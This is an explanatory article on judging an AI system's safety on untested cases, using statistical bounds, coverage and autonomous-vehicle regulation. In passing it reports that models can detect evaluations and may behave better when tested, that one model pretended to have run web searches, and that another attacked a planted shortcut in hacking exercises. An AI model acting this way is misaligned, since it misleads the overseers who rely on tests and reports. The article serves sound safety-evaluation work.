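# Inferring the safety of untested AI behaviours from similarity to tested ones

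## What is inferred, from which tests, and about which cases

Evaluators test the safety of an AI system by running it on a collection of prompts, tasks or scenarios and judging what it does. A general-purpose assistant will encounter far more situations than anyone can test, so a verdict such as "safe to release" also covers untested cases. People usually justify extending the verdict to a new case by its similarity to tested cases in which the system behaved well. The strength of that justification depends on how the evaluators obtained their test cases and exactly what they conclude from the results.

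Suppose an assistant has passed a safety test of 3,000 prompts. Each prompt was a single message in English requesting help with something like weapons, fraud or drug misuse, and the assistant always declined or gave a harmless answer. A hospital now wants to offer the assistant to its patients. One patient will ask in Portuguese, forty messages into a conversation about her treatment, whether she may double her dose tonight. Nobody tested that prompt, but the hospital must judge whether the assistant will answer it safely.

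Each of the 3,000 prompts is a tested case, meaning a prompt, task or scenario on which evaluators ran the system and judged its behaviour. The target set is every case the safety claim covers, tested or not. Here, that is everything patients might ask. A failure is an outcome the evaluators defined in advance as unsafe. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions on the same 90 prompts: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus other non-refusals, and both of those plus gibberish. The expected number of incidents is the number of queries multiplied by the failure rate, so a wider definition can raise the forecast without any change in the model. The hospital would have to decide, for example, whether a vague answer about the dose counts as a failure.

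### The premise that does the work

Written out, the hospital's reasoning looks like this:

1. On the tested cases, the assistant behaved safely.
2. The new case resembles the tested cases in a certain respect.
3. Cases alike in that respect are alike in safety.
4. So the assistant will behave safely on the new case.

Anyone can look up the test record and see that the patient's question, like many of the test prompts, is about the risky use of a drug. But the conclusion follows only if we add a linking premise, that cases alike in that respect are also alike in safety.

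Davies and Russell, in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, show why similarity alone does not justify an inference from one case to another. Bob and John both own 1982 Mustang hatchbacks with the same trim and engine. If John's car is worth about $3,500, Bob's very probably is too, but if John's car is red, nothing follows about the colour of Bob's. The cars are equally similar in both inferences. Only the inference about price is justified, because we know that make, model, year and condition determine a car's price but not its colour. Davies and Russell call such background knowledge a determination rule. In its simplest form, it states that either every case with property P has outcome Q, or no case with property P does. The rule does not specify which, so the tester still has to inspect a case to find out.

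If "asks about the misuse of a drug" were a property of this kind, a single clean test would settle every such request, and the hospital's other tests would be unnecessary. If it is not, further prompts of the same sort add support only for prompts of that sort. Either way, the use of 3,000 prompts contributes less to the inference than the linking premise does.

Philosophers have disagreed about how strongly resemblance alone supports a conclusion. John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant makes the conclusion somewhat more probable. On that view, the hospital could strengthen its case by listing more similarities between the patient's question and the test prompts. The example of the two cars is a reason not to rely on such a list, since a hundred more shared parts would not settle the colour. Known differences also matter. The patient's question differs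 from the test prompts in its language, in the length of the conversation, and in coming from someone who is ill and has a prescription. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), "nobody has ever formulated an acceptable rule" for valid inferences by analogy in general. Anyone making such an inference has to defend the linking premise for the particular subject.

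An all-or-nothing rule is unrealistic for language models. *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988) offers a statistical counterpart called "uniformity". In a workable version for safety testing, testers would choose a similarity measure, which scores how alike two cases are. They would then claim that any two cases scoring above a certain threshold have chances of failure that differ by no more than a stated amount.

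The two obvious bases for such a measure are text embeddings and the model's internal activations. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing an input. Developers already use activations in practice. For GPT-5.6, for example, OpenAI added "activation classifiers" that detect attempts at cyberabuse. Either measure shows only how similar two texts or computations are, so a tester needs separate evidence that similar cases are equally safe.

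### Three claims that need different evidence

"Is it safe?" can mean at least three things, and a test that is useful for one of them may be nearly worthless for another. The failure probability f(x) is the chance that one run of the system on case x ends in failure, and P(x) is how often case x comes up in real use. Software testers call the distribution P the operational profile. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) applies this term to autonomous vehicles.

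The average claim is that failures are rare in use, meaning that the sum of P(x) · f(x) over all cases is small. A region is a part of the target set whose cases testers treat as alike, such as all questions about medication. The region claim is that f(x) is small for every x in a given region, including unusual cases that rarely come up. The search claim is that someone with a given amount of time and skill who looks for a failure will probably not find one.

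One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. For example, an assistant might fail whenever a prompt contains a certain arrangement of symbols, which appears by accident in one conversation in ten million. At a million conversations a day, that is one accidental failure every ten days on average, so the average claim looks excellent. The region claim is false for any region that includes such prompts, and once somebody posts the arrangement online, the search claim is false for anyone who can copy it.

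To support the average claim, a tester needs to know what people actually ask, but does not need to know where the failures are. To support the region claim, the tester needs some reason to think that there is no cluster of failures between the tested points, and usage statistics are little help with this. To support the search claim, the tester needs evidence that capable attackers looked for failures and found none.

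How strongly a failed attack supports a model's safety depends on the attacker. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, illustrates this with invented figures. In one example, a red-team campaign, a planned attempt by testers to provoke failures, would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, that result is nine times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one. If the campaign would succeed against the same share of unsafe models but 85% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign would be only 1.5 times as likely from an acceptable model. Kaur also warns that an expert who sends a hundred probes, adjusting each in light of the last, has run only one trial. A second trial requires someone to start afresh with no shared information.

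All three kinds of evidence appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, and none of the three results below could be worked out from the other two. For behaviour in use, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own employees' coding tasks. Astra drew about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI treats as evidence about internal use more than about public use. For one narrow region, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking exercises and planted a tempting shortcut in the surrounding infrastructure. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that this result "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary" in real settings, because the exercise covered two planted services and one unusual kind of task. For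 attackers, the security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 selected attacks that hide hostile instructions in material the model reads. It estimated that 8.5% would succeed against Astra within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% against Sol.

### When no similarity is needed

A tester can sometimes draw conclusions about untested cases without a linking premise. If the 3,000 prompts are independent random draws from the operational profile, the tested cases differ from the untested ones only by chance, and the tester can use probability theory to calculate how large a difference to allow for.

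Let p be the average failure rate in use. One random draw passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The useful question is how large p could be before a clean record would be a real surprise, with less than one chance in twenty. Setting the probability to 0.05 gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n draws with no failures, the tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the average failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand treated it formally in 1983.

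For the assistant, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which at a million queries a day is 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, possibly zero, but 3,000 clean tests cannot rule out 1,000. Lowering the bound to ten failures a day would take 300,000 clean tests.

Tests provide stronger evidence about common failures than about rare ones. Kaur considers AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. A model that fails on 1% of such requests would get through all 520 without a failure only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. A model that fails on 0.1% would get through without a failure 59.4% of the time, so the same result is close to worthless as evidence against the lower rate.

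Even a perfect random sample supports only the claim about the average. The hospital learns that at most about one query in a thousand goes wrong, but not which ones, so the question about doubling the dose might be among them.

The derivation also assumes independence, which test sets often lack. Authors commonly write a modest number of templates and reword each many times. Suppose the 3,000 prompts are 120 templates with 25 rewordings each, and outcomes within a template have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, which leaves the equivalent of about 880 independent prompts and raises the bound from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%. Kaur regards putting the reduced number into the formula as a rough approximation, though there is no doubt that the bound rises.

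Random sampling can also help after developers have found and fixed failures. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, ask how likely the next session is to produce a new kind of failure. The classic estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of draws. If twelve kinds each appeared once in 3,000 sessions, the estimated chance would be 0.4%. Li and colleagues replace this estimate with an upper bound that stays valid however often testers check the results and whenever they stop. Their method does not assume that cases similar to safe ones are also safe. It does still require a judgement of similarity to decide which failures are of the same kind, and one option they mention is closeness in an embedding.

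### Why safety tests are rarely a random sample

Most safety tests do not sample the operational profile, and are not meant to. OpenAI built the main content-safety tests for Astra around conversations that its existing models were handling badly, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Such tests are a sensible way to find things to fix, but a 3/n bound computed from them applies only to the failure rate among similar prompts.

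Kaur measured the gap by comparing two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. In a neural embedding, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.19 to one another and 0.055 to the real queries. A simple word-count method gave almost the same figures. Some of this difference is unsurprising, since texts about a few subjects will resemble one another. The real queries also came from ordinary users, and attackers' prompts might be much closer to the tests. Kaur's logical point does not depend on the measurement. A model could fail only on a kind of prompt that testers almost never pick and users send all the time, so a test that found no failures would be compatible with any failure rate in use.

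Treating hard tests as conservative requires another linking premise, and a fairly bold one: that an assistant that copes with the worst requests will also cope with mild ones. The prompts are hard because earlier models failed on them, and a new model may fail somewhere else. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) checked whether OpenAI's hard prompts could predict if a type of forbidden content would become more or less common with the next model. Where the true rate had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the hard prompts gave the right direction 54% of the time, little better than chance.

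Williams and colleagues' own method comes closer to random draws from the operational profile. They take real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. For the same types of content, this method correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall 92% of the time. Over 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that every rate would stay the same did about as well overall, because many rates hardly changed. The worst forecast was for how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

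Two limits remain even when the simulation is faithful. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The conversations also come from the past, so the forecast holds only if next month's users behave like last month's. This similarity premise about whole populations of prompts is much easier to defend than one about a single unseen prompt, but a powerful new feature can change what people ask for. The hospital is in a weaker position than OpenAI because it has no earlier conversations between patients and an assistant. It could use conversations from elsewhere, but when Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

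Models can also distinguish tests from real conversations. In the same study, a detector based on GPT-5.2 classified as tests at least 98.9% of the runs from every type of conventional evaluation, but only 5.38% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, then a test prompt and an ordinary request on the same subject differ in a way that directly affects safety, even if their embeddings are similar.

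### One prompt, many runs

The record of past safe behaviour is also open to some doubt. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal in one run and a harmful answer in another. "The assistant is safe on this prompt" is therefore a statement about the failure probability f(x), which a handful of runs can only estimate.

If the failure probability on a prompt is p, then N independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. At p = 2%, five runs all pass with probability 0.98^5, or about 90%, so a tester who runs each prompt five times will record about nine in ten such prompts as clean. To have a 95% chance of catching a 2% failure probability, the tester would need 149 runs of that prompt. After five clean runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is still about 45%. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*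 (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) found that many prompts with five clean runs failed when sampled further.

None of this invalidates the 3/n bound, provided that each draw is a fresh prompt run once. The bound applies to the failure rate averaged over prompts and runs. But an average rate of 0.1% could mean that one prompt in a thousand fails every time, or that every prompt fails once in a thousand runs. Similarity can help find the failing prompts in the first case, but not in the second, where every prompt is equally likely to fail.

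Evaluators mostly use another language model to judge the answers, which adds a further source of error. Broadwater and Broadwater checked their judge against a human reader on 200 responses, and it caught 76% of the failures that the human saw. If the judge of the 3,000 prompts missed failures at the same rate, finding no failures would bound only the rate of those it can catch, and the bound on all failures would rise from 0.1% to about 0.13%. This correction is small, but it would be much larger if the judge missed the kinds of failure nobody has thought of, and checking it on familiar failures would not reveal that.

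### Confidence in the claim, and two older fields

Developers and regulators increasingly want such reasoning set out in a safety case, a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) distinguish a safety case's main claim from how confident a reader should be in it. They give the example of a weather forecaster who predicts sun and whose predictions of sun come true 19 times in 20. The forecast is distinct from the forecaster's reliability, even when both involve probabilities.

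The rule of three gives both a claim ("below 0.1%") and a confidence in it ("95%"). The 95% accounts only for chance variation in the sample. Doubts about whether the prompts match what patients ask, whether the runs are independent and whether the judge is accurate reduce confidence further, and they add up quickly. In a fragment of a safety case with just seven components, Barrett and colleagues needed 99.3% confidence in every component to reach 95% for the whole. The hospital also has to decide whether its patients should bear the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after testing and repair.

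Makers of autonomous vehicles and regulators of medicines have been drawing conclusions about untested cases from tested ones for longer than AI developers have. A carmaker cannot test every combination of road, weather and traffic, so it defines an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it has designed the vehicle to drive, and must state how well its driving scenarios represent those conditions. Zhao and colleagues treat miles driven in ordinary traffic as random draws from the operational profile and distinguish them from scenarios that engineers pick for their difficulty. The same distinction applies between real conversations and hard prompts. Medical regulators approve drugs for people unlike those in the trials and justify doing so by pointing to shared biological causes. Both comparisons are limited in a way that matters for the search claim, because some users deliberately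 write prompts to make an assistant fail, whereas few people arrange traffic to make a car crash.

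## Dividing the possible cases into regions and claiming coverage: autonomous vehicles

Developers of autonomous vehicles face the same problem as the hospital, but their cases are easier to specify. Engineers can list road conditions, such as the speed limit, the number of lanes and whether the surface is wet, and divide each into ranges. Coverage is the share of the resulting regions, or of the combinations of conditions, that their tests have reached. It helps engineers find gaps in a test programme, but people often read it as a measure of safety. To measure safety, they would also need a reason to think that the cases in each region are alike, and figures for how often each region comes up on the road.

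### From an operational design domain to one test

A developer starts by writing down the operational design domain (ODD). A robotaxi company might choose the streets and freeways of one metropolitan area, at up to 105 km/h, day or night, in any weather except snow. Zhao and colleagues point out that an ODD resembles an operational profile without the frequencies. This example includes heavy rain but does not specify whether it occurs on two days a year or two hundred.

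Engineers then describe the driving situations inside the ODD at four levels of detail:

- A functional scenario is a description in ordinary language, such as "another car cuts in ahead on the freeway and brakes".
- An abstract scenario puts the same description into a format that a computer can read, with a fixed vocabulary for lanes, vehicles and their positions.
- A logical scenario gives each variable a range. The vehicle might travel at 80 to 105 km/h, the gap after the cut-in might be 5 to 50 metres, and the other car might brake at 1 to 8 m/s².
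- A concrete scenario takes one value from each range, for instance 100 km/h, 20 metres and 4 m/s².

Simulators and test tracks can run only concrete scenarios, so each tested case is a concrete scenario that stands for a region, the logical scenario. A developer who runs forty concrete cut-ins without a collision and reports that the vehicle handles cut-ins is generalising from forty combinations of speed, gap and braking to every combination within the logical scenario's ranges.

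Physics supports part of that step. Stopping distance varies smoothly with speed, so a vehicle that stops with eight metres to spare at 100 km/h will very probably stop in time at 99. The software gives less support, because the planning code may switch from braking to changing lanes at a certain gap, and two cut-ins that differ by half a metre can then lead to different manoeuvres. A tester who knows where the switch happens can put the boundary between two regions there, but if one large neural network does all the driving, perhaps nobody knows where it happens.

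A representative scenario is not always typical of its region. The French transport directorate, DGITM (2023), describes scenarios that stand for whole families, but it also recognises scenarios that matter because they are rare but critical, or because they are a traditional part of driving lessons and tests. A vehicle's success in a driving-test manoeuvre supports a claim about the whole family only if the other scenarios in the family are similar in the respects that affect safety.

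Many developers also make a stronger assumption, that a vehicle which handles a dangerous scenario will handle milder ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that most test methods assume this, although it need not be true. A vehicle might brake hard and safely when a car cuts in 8 metres ahead. If the car cuts in at 30 metres, the vehicle's software might calculate that there is room to change lanes, and the vehicle might hit a motorcycle in the other lane. OpenAI's hard prompts had a similar weakness when used to predict failures in real use.

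The size of the regions matters as much as their boundaries. A developer who declares the entire operational design domain (ODD) to be a single region can cover it with one test. Smaller regions contain cases that are more alike, but there are more of them to test. DGITM (2025) acknowledges this tension and uses broad functional descriptions so that its finite list of scenarios can span the range of possibilities. That is reasonable for a checklist, but "100% of functional scenarios covered" then gives very little information about which speeds and gaps between vehicles were tested within each scenario.

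### Nearly ten million combinations

Suppose the developer picks ten conditions, such as weather, lighting, road type and traffic density, and allows five values for each. That gives 5^10 = 9,765,625 combinations. At a minute of computing per test, a thousand simulators could run them all in about a week. With five more conditions, the total rises to 30.5 billion, and the same thousand simulators would need 58 years. These counts exclude variation within a value, such as the different kinds of weather that fall under "light rain".

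Software testers usually respond by covering pairs. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair of conditions has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, so there are 1,125 value pairs to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, one for each pair of conditions, so at least 25 tests are needed. A carefully constructed set of fewer than a hundred can cover every value pair. A developer can therefore truthfully report 100% pairwise coverage after testing about one in 100,000 of the possible combinations.

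Pairwise coverage catches failures that two conditions together are enough to cause. It can miss a failure that needs three, such as a low sun, a wet road and temporary lane markings. There are 15,000 possible triples of values, and 80 tests can contain at most 9,600 of them, so more than a third go untested. Pairwise coverage also ignores the order and timing of events, unless the developer has made those into conditions, and it gives common and rare combinations the same weight. Zhao and colleagues make a more basic criticism of coverage in general, that it divides continuous scales at arbitrary points. If the five values for the gap are 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 metres, no test will find a failure that occurs only between 28 and 31 metres, whatever the level of coverage.

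The coverage goal also has to include repetition, because traffic and sensors vary from run to run. *7.5 Coverage*, part of the standards body ASAM's documentation for a language that describes driving scenarios, gives an example. A team might require cut-ins from the left and from the right, with every kind of vehicle, and at least 50 runs of each combination in street driving. If a combination had a 2% chance of failure on each run, all 50 runs would still succeed 36% of the time.

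Most of these runs take place in simulators, so the developer also needs a premise that simulated results match those on real roads. Zhao and colleagues work through an invented case in which 17 of 500 scenarios on real roads end in a near miss (3.4%), against 45 of 2,000 comparable ones in simulation (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, and these figures give only about 83%, so the simulator fails. Even a simulator that passed might produce different kinds of near misses from those on the road, in which case its results for individual regions would be wrong even though its overall rate was right.

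### Why coverage is not an estimate of risk

In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990), Hamlet and Taylor found that dividing a program's inputs into parts and testing each part, as people usually practised it, was worth little as a source of confidence after all the tests had passed. Testers had long believed that this method must be better than picking inputs at random. Hamlet and Taylor found that it helps when testers draw the parts narrowly around the faults they expect, so that tests in some parts have a good chance of failing. Zhao and colleagues apply the argument to vehicles. Even after 100% coverage by some criterion, the probability of a crash in the next randomly chosen scenario is still unknown.

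The reason is visible in the formula for total risk. Let u_i be region i's share of use and θ_i the probability of failure in a case drawn from that region as real traffic would draw it. Then

total risk = u_1 · θ_1 + u_2 · θ_2 + … + u_n · θ_n.

Coverage shows that each region has received some tests, but not how much of the system's use falls in each region (the u's) or how often the system fails there (the θ's). In an invented example with three regions, ordinary driving makes up 90% of use and fails once in 100,000 cases, rain at night makes up 9% and fails once in 10,000, and roadworks make up 1% and fail once in 100. The overall failure rate is 0.000009 + 0.000009 + 0.0001 = 0.000118, and roadworks account for 85% of it. If a summer of construction doubles the share of roadworks to 2%, at the expense of ordinary driving, the overall failure rate rises to about 0.000218, while coverage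 stays at 100%.

The formula can also turn region-by-region tests into an estimate of risk, provided that someone has measured the shares and that the tests within each region match the mix of situations in real traffic, or are reweighted to match it. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and all of them pass. If the tests were random draws from all driving, the 3/n bound puts total risk below 0.3%. If they were split into 100 tests in each of ten regions, the results still allow a failure probability of about 3% in a single region, and the worst case is that this is the busiest region. If that region accounts for half of all driving, the bound on total risk is 0.5 × 3% = 1.5%, five times the bound from 1,000 random tests.

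### Random tests against tests region by region

Developers nevertheless have a good reason to choose their scenarios. American drivers kill roughly one person for every 100 million miles driven, so by the 3/n bound a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that its vehicles do better. Dangerous situations are rare in ordinary traffic, but a simulator can produce as many as the engineers want. For finding and repairing faults, choosing cases looks clearly better than waiting for them to occur.

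Zhao and colleagues show that it depends on where the faults are. In their model, which they adapt from earlier work on software, a vehicle has a single failure region with total probability q. If any test hits it, engineers repair it completely and break nothing else, so the risk drops to zero. If no test hits it, the risk stays at q. After t random tests the expected residual risk is therefore

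q · (1 − q)^t.

With q = 0.001 and t = 1,000 this is 0.001 × 0.999^1,000, or about 0.00037.

Now divide the ODD into ten regions, give each 100 tests, and suppose that all the failures lie in one region with a share u of use. Within that region, a test drawn as traffic would draw it fails with probability q/u. Tests in the other nine regions can find nothing, so the expected residual risk is

q · (1 − q/u)^100.

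| Failing region's share of use | Chance that one test there fails | Expected residual risk, 100 tests per region | Expected residual risk, 1,000 random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.00000003 | 0.00037 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.00037 | 0.00037 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.00082 | 0.00037 |

If the failing region has 1% of use, random testing sends only about ten tests there, and dividing the budget equally sends a hundred. The chance of missing the fault falls from 37% to about one in 38,000. If the region has half of use, random testing sends about 500 tests and the equal division still sends a hundred, so the developer spends 900 tests on regions where nothing is wrong and misses the fault 82% of the time. The two methods break even when the failing region's share of use equals its share of the tests, here one tenth. (In the paper's last sentence on the busy region, the expected risk from scenario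 testing comes out "lower", but the argument before it gives a higher one.)

A fault may also affect all the regions, as when a camera misjudges distance in many different situations. Dividing the cases then makes no difference, and chosen tests beat random ones only if each is more likely to provoke the failure, as deliberately difficult scenarios often are. But finding more faults does not necessarily reduce risk more. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each show up, on average, once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing dozens of those does less for the user than repairing a single fault that appears every five years.

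The assumption of perfect repair makes both methods look better than they are. It is least plausible where a single trained network does all the driving, because retraining the network to fix one behaviour can change others. Even so, a developer who suspects that rare situations hide serious faults should test those situations far more often than they occur in traffic, and then use a separate random sample to estimate the remaining risk, because the same 1,000 tests seldom serve both purposes well.

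### What the new UN rules require

In June 2026 the vehicle-standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe approved two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm Sidley, says they are based on a safety case rather than a single clear-cut performance metric. The official session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) likewise describe drafts that rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

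The regulation addresses coverage through the safety case. Foretellix, which sells coverage software, quotes the relevant paragraphs in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. Under paragraph 7.3.2.14, the manufacturer must explain how it selected scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable situations, including ones where the system must abandon the trip and bring the vehicle to safety. Paragraph 7.3.2.16(a) calls for the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". Under paragraph 8.3.2.1.2, the assessor then checks whether the combined results from simulation, test tracks and real roads cover enough to support the manufacturer's claims. Inside Global Tech similarly expected regulators to audit the scenario analysis in its *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written before the vote.

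In the paragraphs that Foretellix quotes, the manufacturer proposes both the metric and the target, and "reasonable" is left to judgement. Those paragraphs don't support Foretellix's claim that miles driven are not evidence, since real-road testing is one of the three sources an assessor has to consider. The European Commission has proposed a more specific account of "coverage". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the proposal would judge coverage by the operating environment, the driving skills shown, the types of scenario and compliance with the rules of the road, and would state that none of these alone can robustly document it. Under a companion proposal from the Commission, manufacturers would be asked to justify the number of scenarios they chose, but GlobalAutoRegs notes that it removes a reference to statistical methods for setting the sample size.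 Both proposals concern a guidance document, which can explain the rules but adds no obligations. Negotiators plan to adopt it in March 2027.

Whether an assessor may change the tests matters for the linking premise, because a manufacturer could tune its vehicle, deliberately or not, to the exact scenarios in its file. If the assessor moves the gap from 20 metres to 23 and the vehicle still brakes in time, that is a little evidence for the premise. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the engineering association SAE proposed in April 2026 that assessors be able to request evidence on missing scenarios and on variations of tested ones, with different starting conditions or parameter ranges, inside the ODD, at its edge or beyond it.

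Nothing in the drafting record indicates that this proposal became part of the regulation. The working group's May status report lists three accepted proposals, and SAE's is not among them. The summary of the final changes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) mentions numbering, fallback requirements and data recording, but not varying scenarios. The rules do provide for confirmatory testing by the assessor. In a separate proposal, SAE described the purpose of this testing as checking the accuracy of the manufacturer's results, a narrower task than looking for failures between the tested points. The European Commission's proposed guidance would let the assessor use the system description and the safety claims to choose confirmatory scenarios, and test at or outside the boundary of the ODD.

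The June vote did not by itself make either text binding on manufacturers. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that twelve parties, including China, the European Union, Japan and the United States, established the Global Technical Regulation by consensus on 24 June, with Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstaining. The regulation takes effect in a country only through that country's own process. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, explains that a party may adopt all or part of such a regulation, or give written notice that it cannot.

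UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a different treaty, the 1958 Agreement, under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. It was still a draft in the treaty notification of 30 July (United Nations, 2026). It will be adopted, and enter into force the same day, unless more than one fifth of the treaty's parties object within a six-month period that ends in late January 2027. As of early December 2026, it is not yet in force. Once in force, it will not bind a party that has notified its disagreement or its intention not to apply it.

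### Conditions that nobody listed

Every method so far divides up situations that somebody has thought of. The international standard ISO 21448 addresses the rest. It covers harm that occurs when a vehicle's sensors and software work as designed, but the design is inadequate for the situation. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers can change the design to handle known hazardous scenarios, or exclude them from the ODD. Unknown hazardous scenarios are more difficult, and developers have to make them rarer by searching for them and moving them into the known group.

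A triggering condition is a circumstance that brings out the inadequacy, such as a white lorry against a bright sky. According to guidance from the University of York, simulation and similar methods can show how a system reacts to known triggering conditions but are less suited to arguing that it will withstand unknown ones, so some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary. The open road contains things that no engineer put into the simulator. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to gaps in knowledge, which lead to incomplete requirements and then to incomplete tests. When this happens, tests can cover 100% of the listed cases and still miss cases that were never listed.

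Random driving can provide some information about the missing cases, because I. J. Good's estimate of the chance of meeting something new applies to randomly sampled trips as it does to chat sessions. Scenarios that engineers choose give no such estimate, because engineers can only choose what they know about. Good's method estimates how often something new will appear, but not how much damage it will do.

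### Waymo's record in 2026

In 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo produced unusually good evidence for claims about overall crash rates and a clear counterexample to claims of coverage. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. On 11 November, California barred those cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that no collision or injury resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year.

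The 82% figure supports the average claim. It comes from trips on public roads, so it includes rain, roadworks and school runs in roughly the proportions Waymo's passengers met them, without any assumption that one region resembles another. But it applies to future trips only if the future resembles the past. Waymo was updating its software and extending its service while the miles accumulated, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a constant failure rate is only an approximation when the software or the surroundings change. The comparison would be a poor guide to safety in a new city with heavy snow.

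The cars that entered the construction closure would refute any claim that Waymo's cars were safe throughout their freeway ODD, including closures, with no need for statistics. They would have little effect on an average, because closures are a small share of driving. Since nobody was hurt, such incidents would add nothing to the count of injury crashes even if they happened every week. The same fleet would have a different record if failure were defined as entering a closed road.

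A handful of incidents in one region also matters more than it would with human drivers, because Waymo's cars run closely related software. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, we learn little about the next driver. When several Waymo cars misread one, others would probably make the same mistake at similar closures. Waymo sensibly responded by taking the region out of the target set. As of 18 November, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, where the claim about injury crashes was mostly used and the freeway problem did not arise.

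Neither fact helps much with the search claim. Pranksters do interfere with robotaxis, but 270 million miles driven in mostly cooperative traffic are weak evidence about what a determined person could make a robotaxi do.

### Prompts have no agreed list of conditions

Some of this applies almost unchanged to the hospital's assistant. The formula for total risk holds for any division of prompts into regions, so the hospital needs to know both how often the assistant fails on questions about doses and how often patients ask them. If dose questions are rare but dangerous, the hospital should test many more of them than a random sample would contain, and use a separate random sample to estimate the overall failure rate. It can also narrow the target set, as Waymo did, by offering the assistant only for appointments and directions. That is harder to enforce than a ban on freeways, because a patient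 who asks about parking can then mention her tablets.

Dividing cases into regions works less well for prompts than for vehicles. For vehicles, the conditions have units and an order, and a gap of 23 metres lies between 20 and 25 whoever measures it. Even so, the UN regulations took about ten years to negotiate, and the list of conditions is still open to argument. In May 2026 the experts considered a proposal to count animals among the other road users, and some asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects. There is no comparable list for prompts. The hospital could list ten conditions with five values each, including language, length of conversation, type of drug and the patient's mood, and would have the same 9,765,625 combinations. But each combination would contain countless wordings, and another hospital could choose ten other conditions with equal justification, so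 full coverage of one list might leave most of the other untested.

Vehicle regulators may soon face part of this difficulty. In October 2026 Japan asked the UN working group to consider end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does all the driving, because of concerns that outsiders can see little of how the model makes decisions and that the cause of an accident is hard to trace. In these systems, the boundaries that matter for safety lie inside the model rather than in features of the road such as lanes and speed limits.

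RACA, a set of coverage criteria for language models published in February 2026, looks for regions in a model's internal activations. It uses a small collection of known jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's refusals, to find activation patterns associated with safety-related concepts. It then scores a set of test prompts by how fully they activate those patterns, singly and in combination. Testers could use the score to find that 3,000 differently worded prompts all activate the same few patterns, which a list of topics would not reveal. But because the patterns come from known attacks, the score may miss a new kind of attack, just as a list of triggering conditions for a vehicle can miss one that occurs on the road. The score also includes no usage shares or failure probabilities, so a hospital that wanted to estimate risk would still have to measure both.

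## Choosing a measure of similarity and checking that it tracks safety

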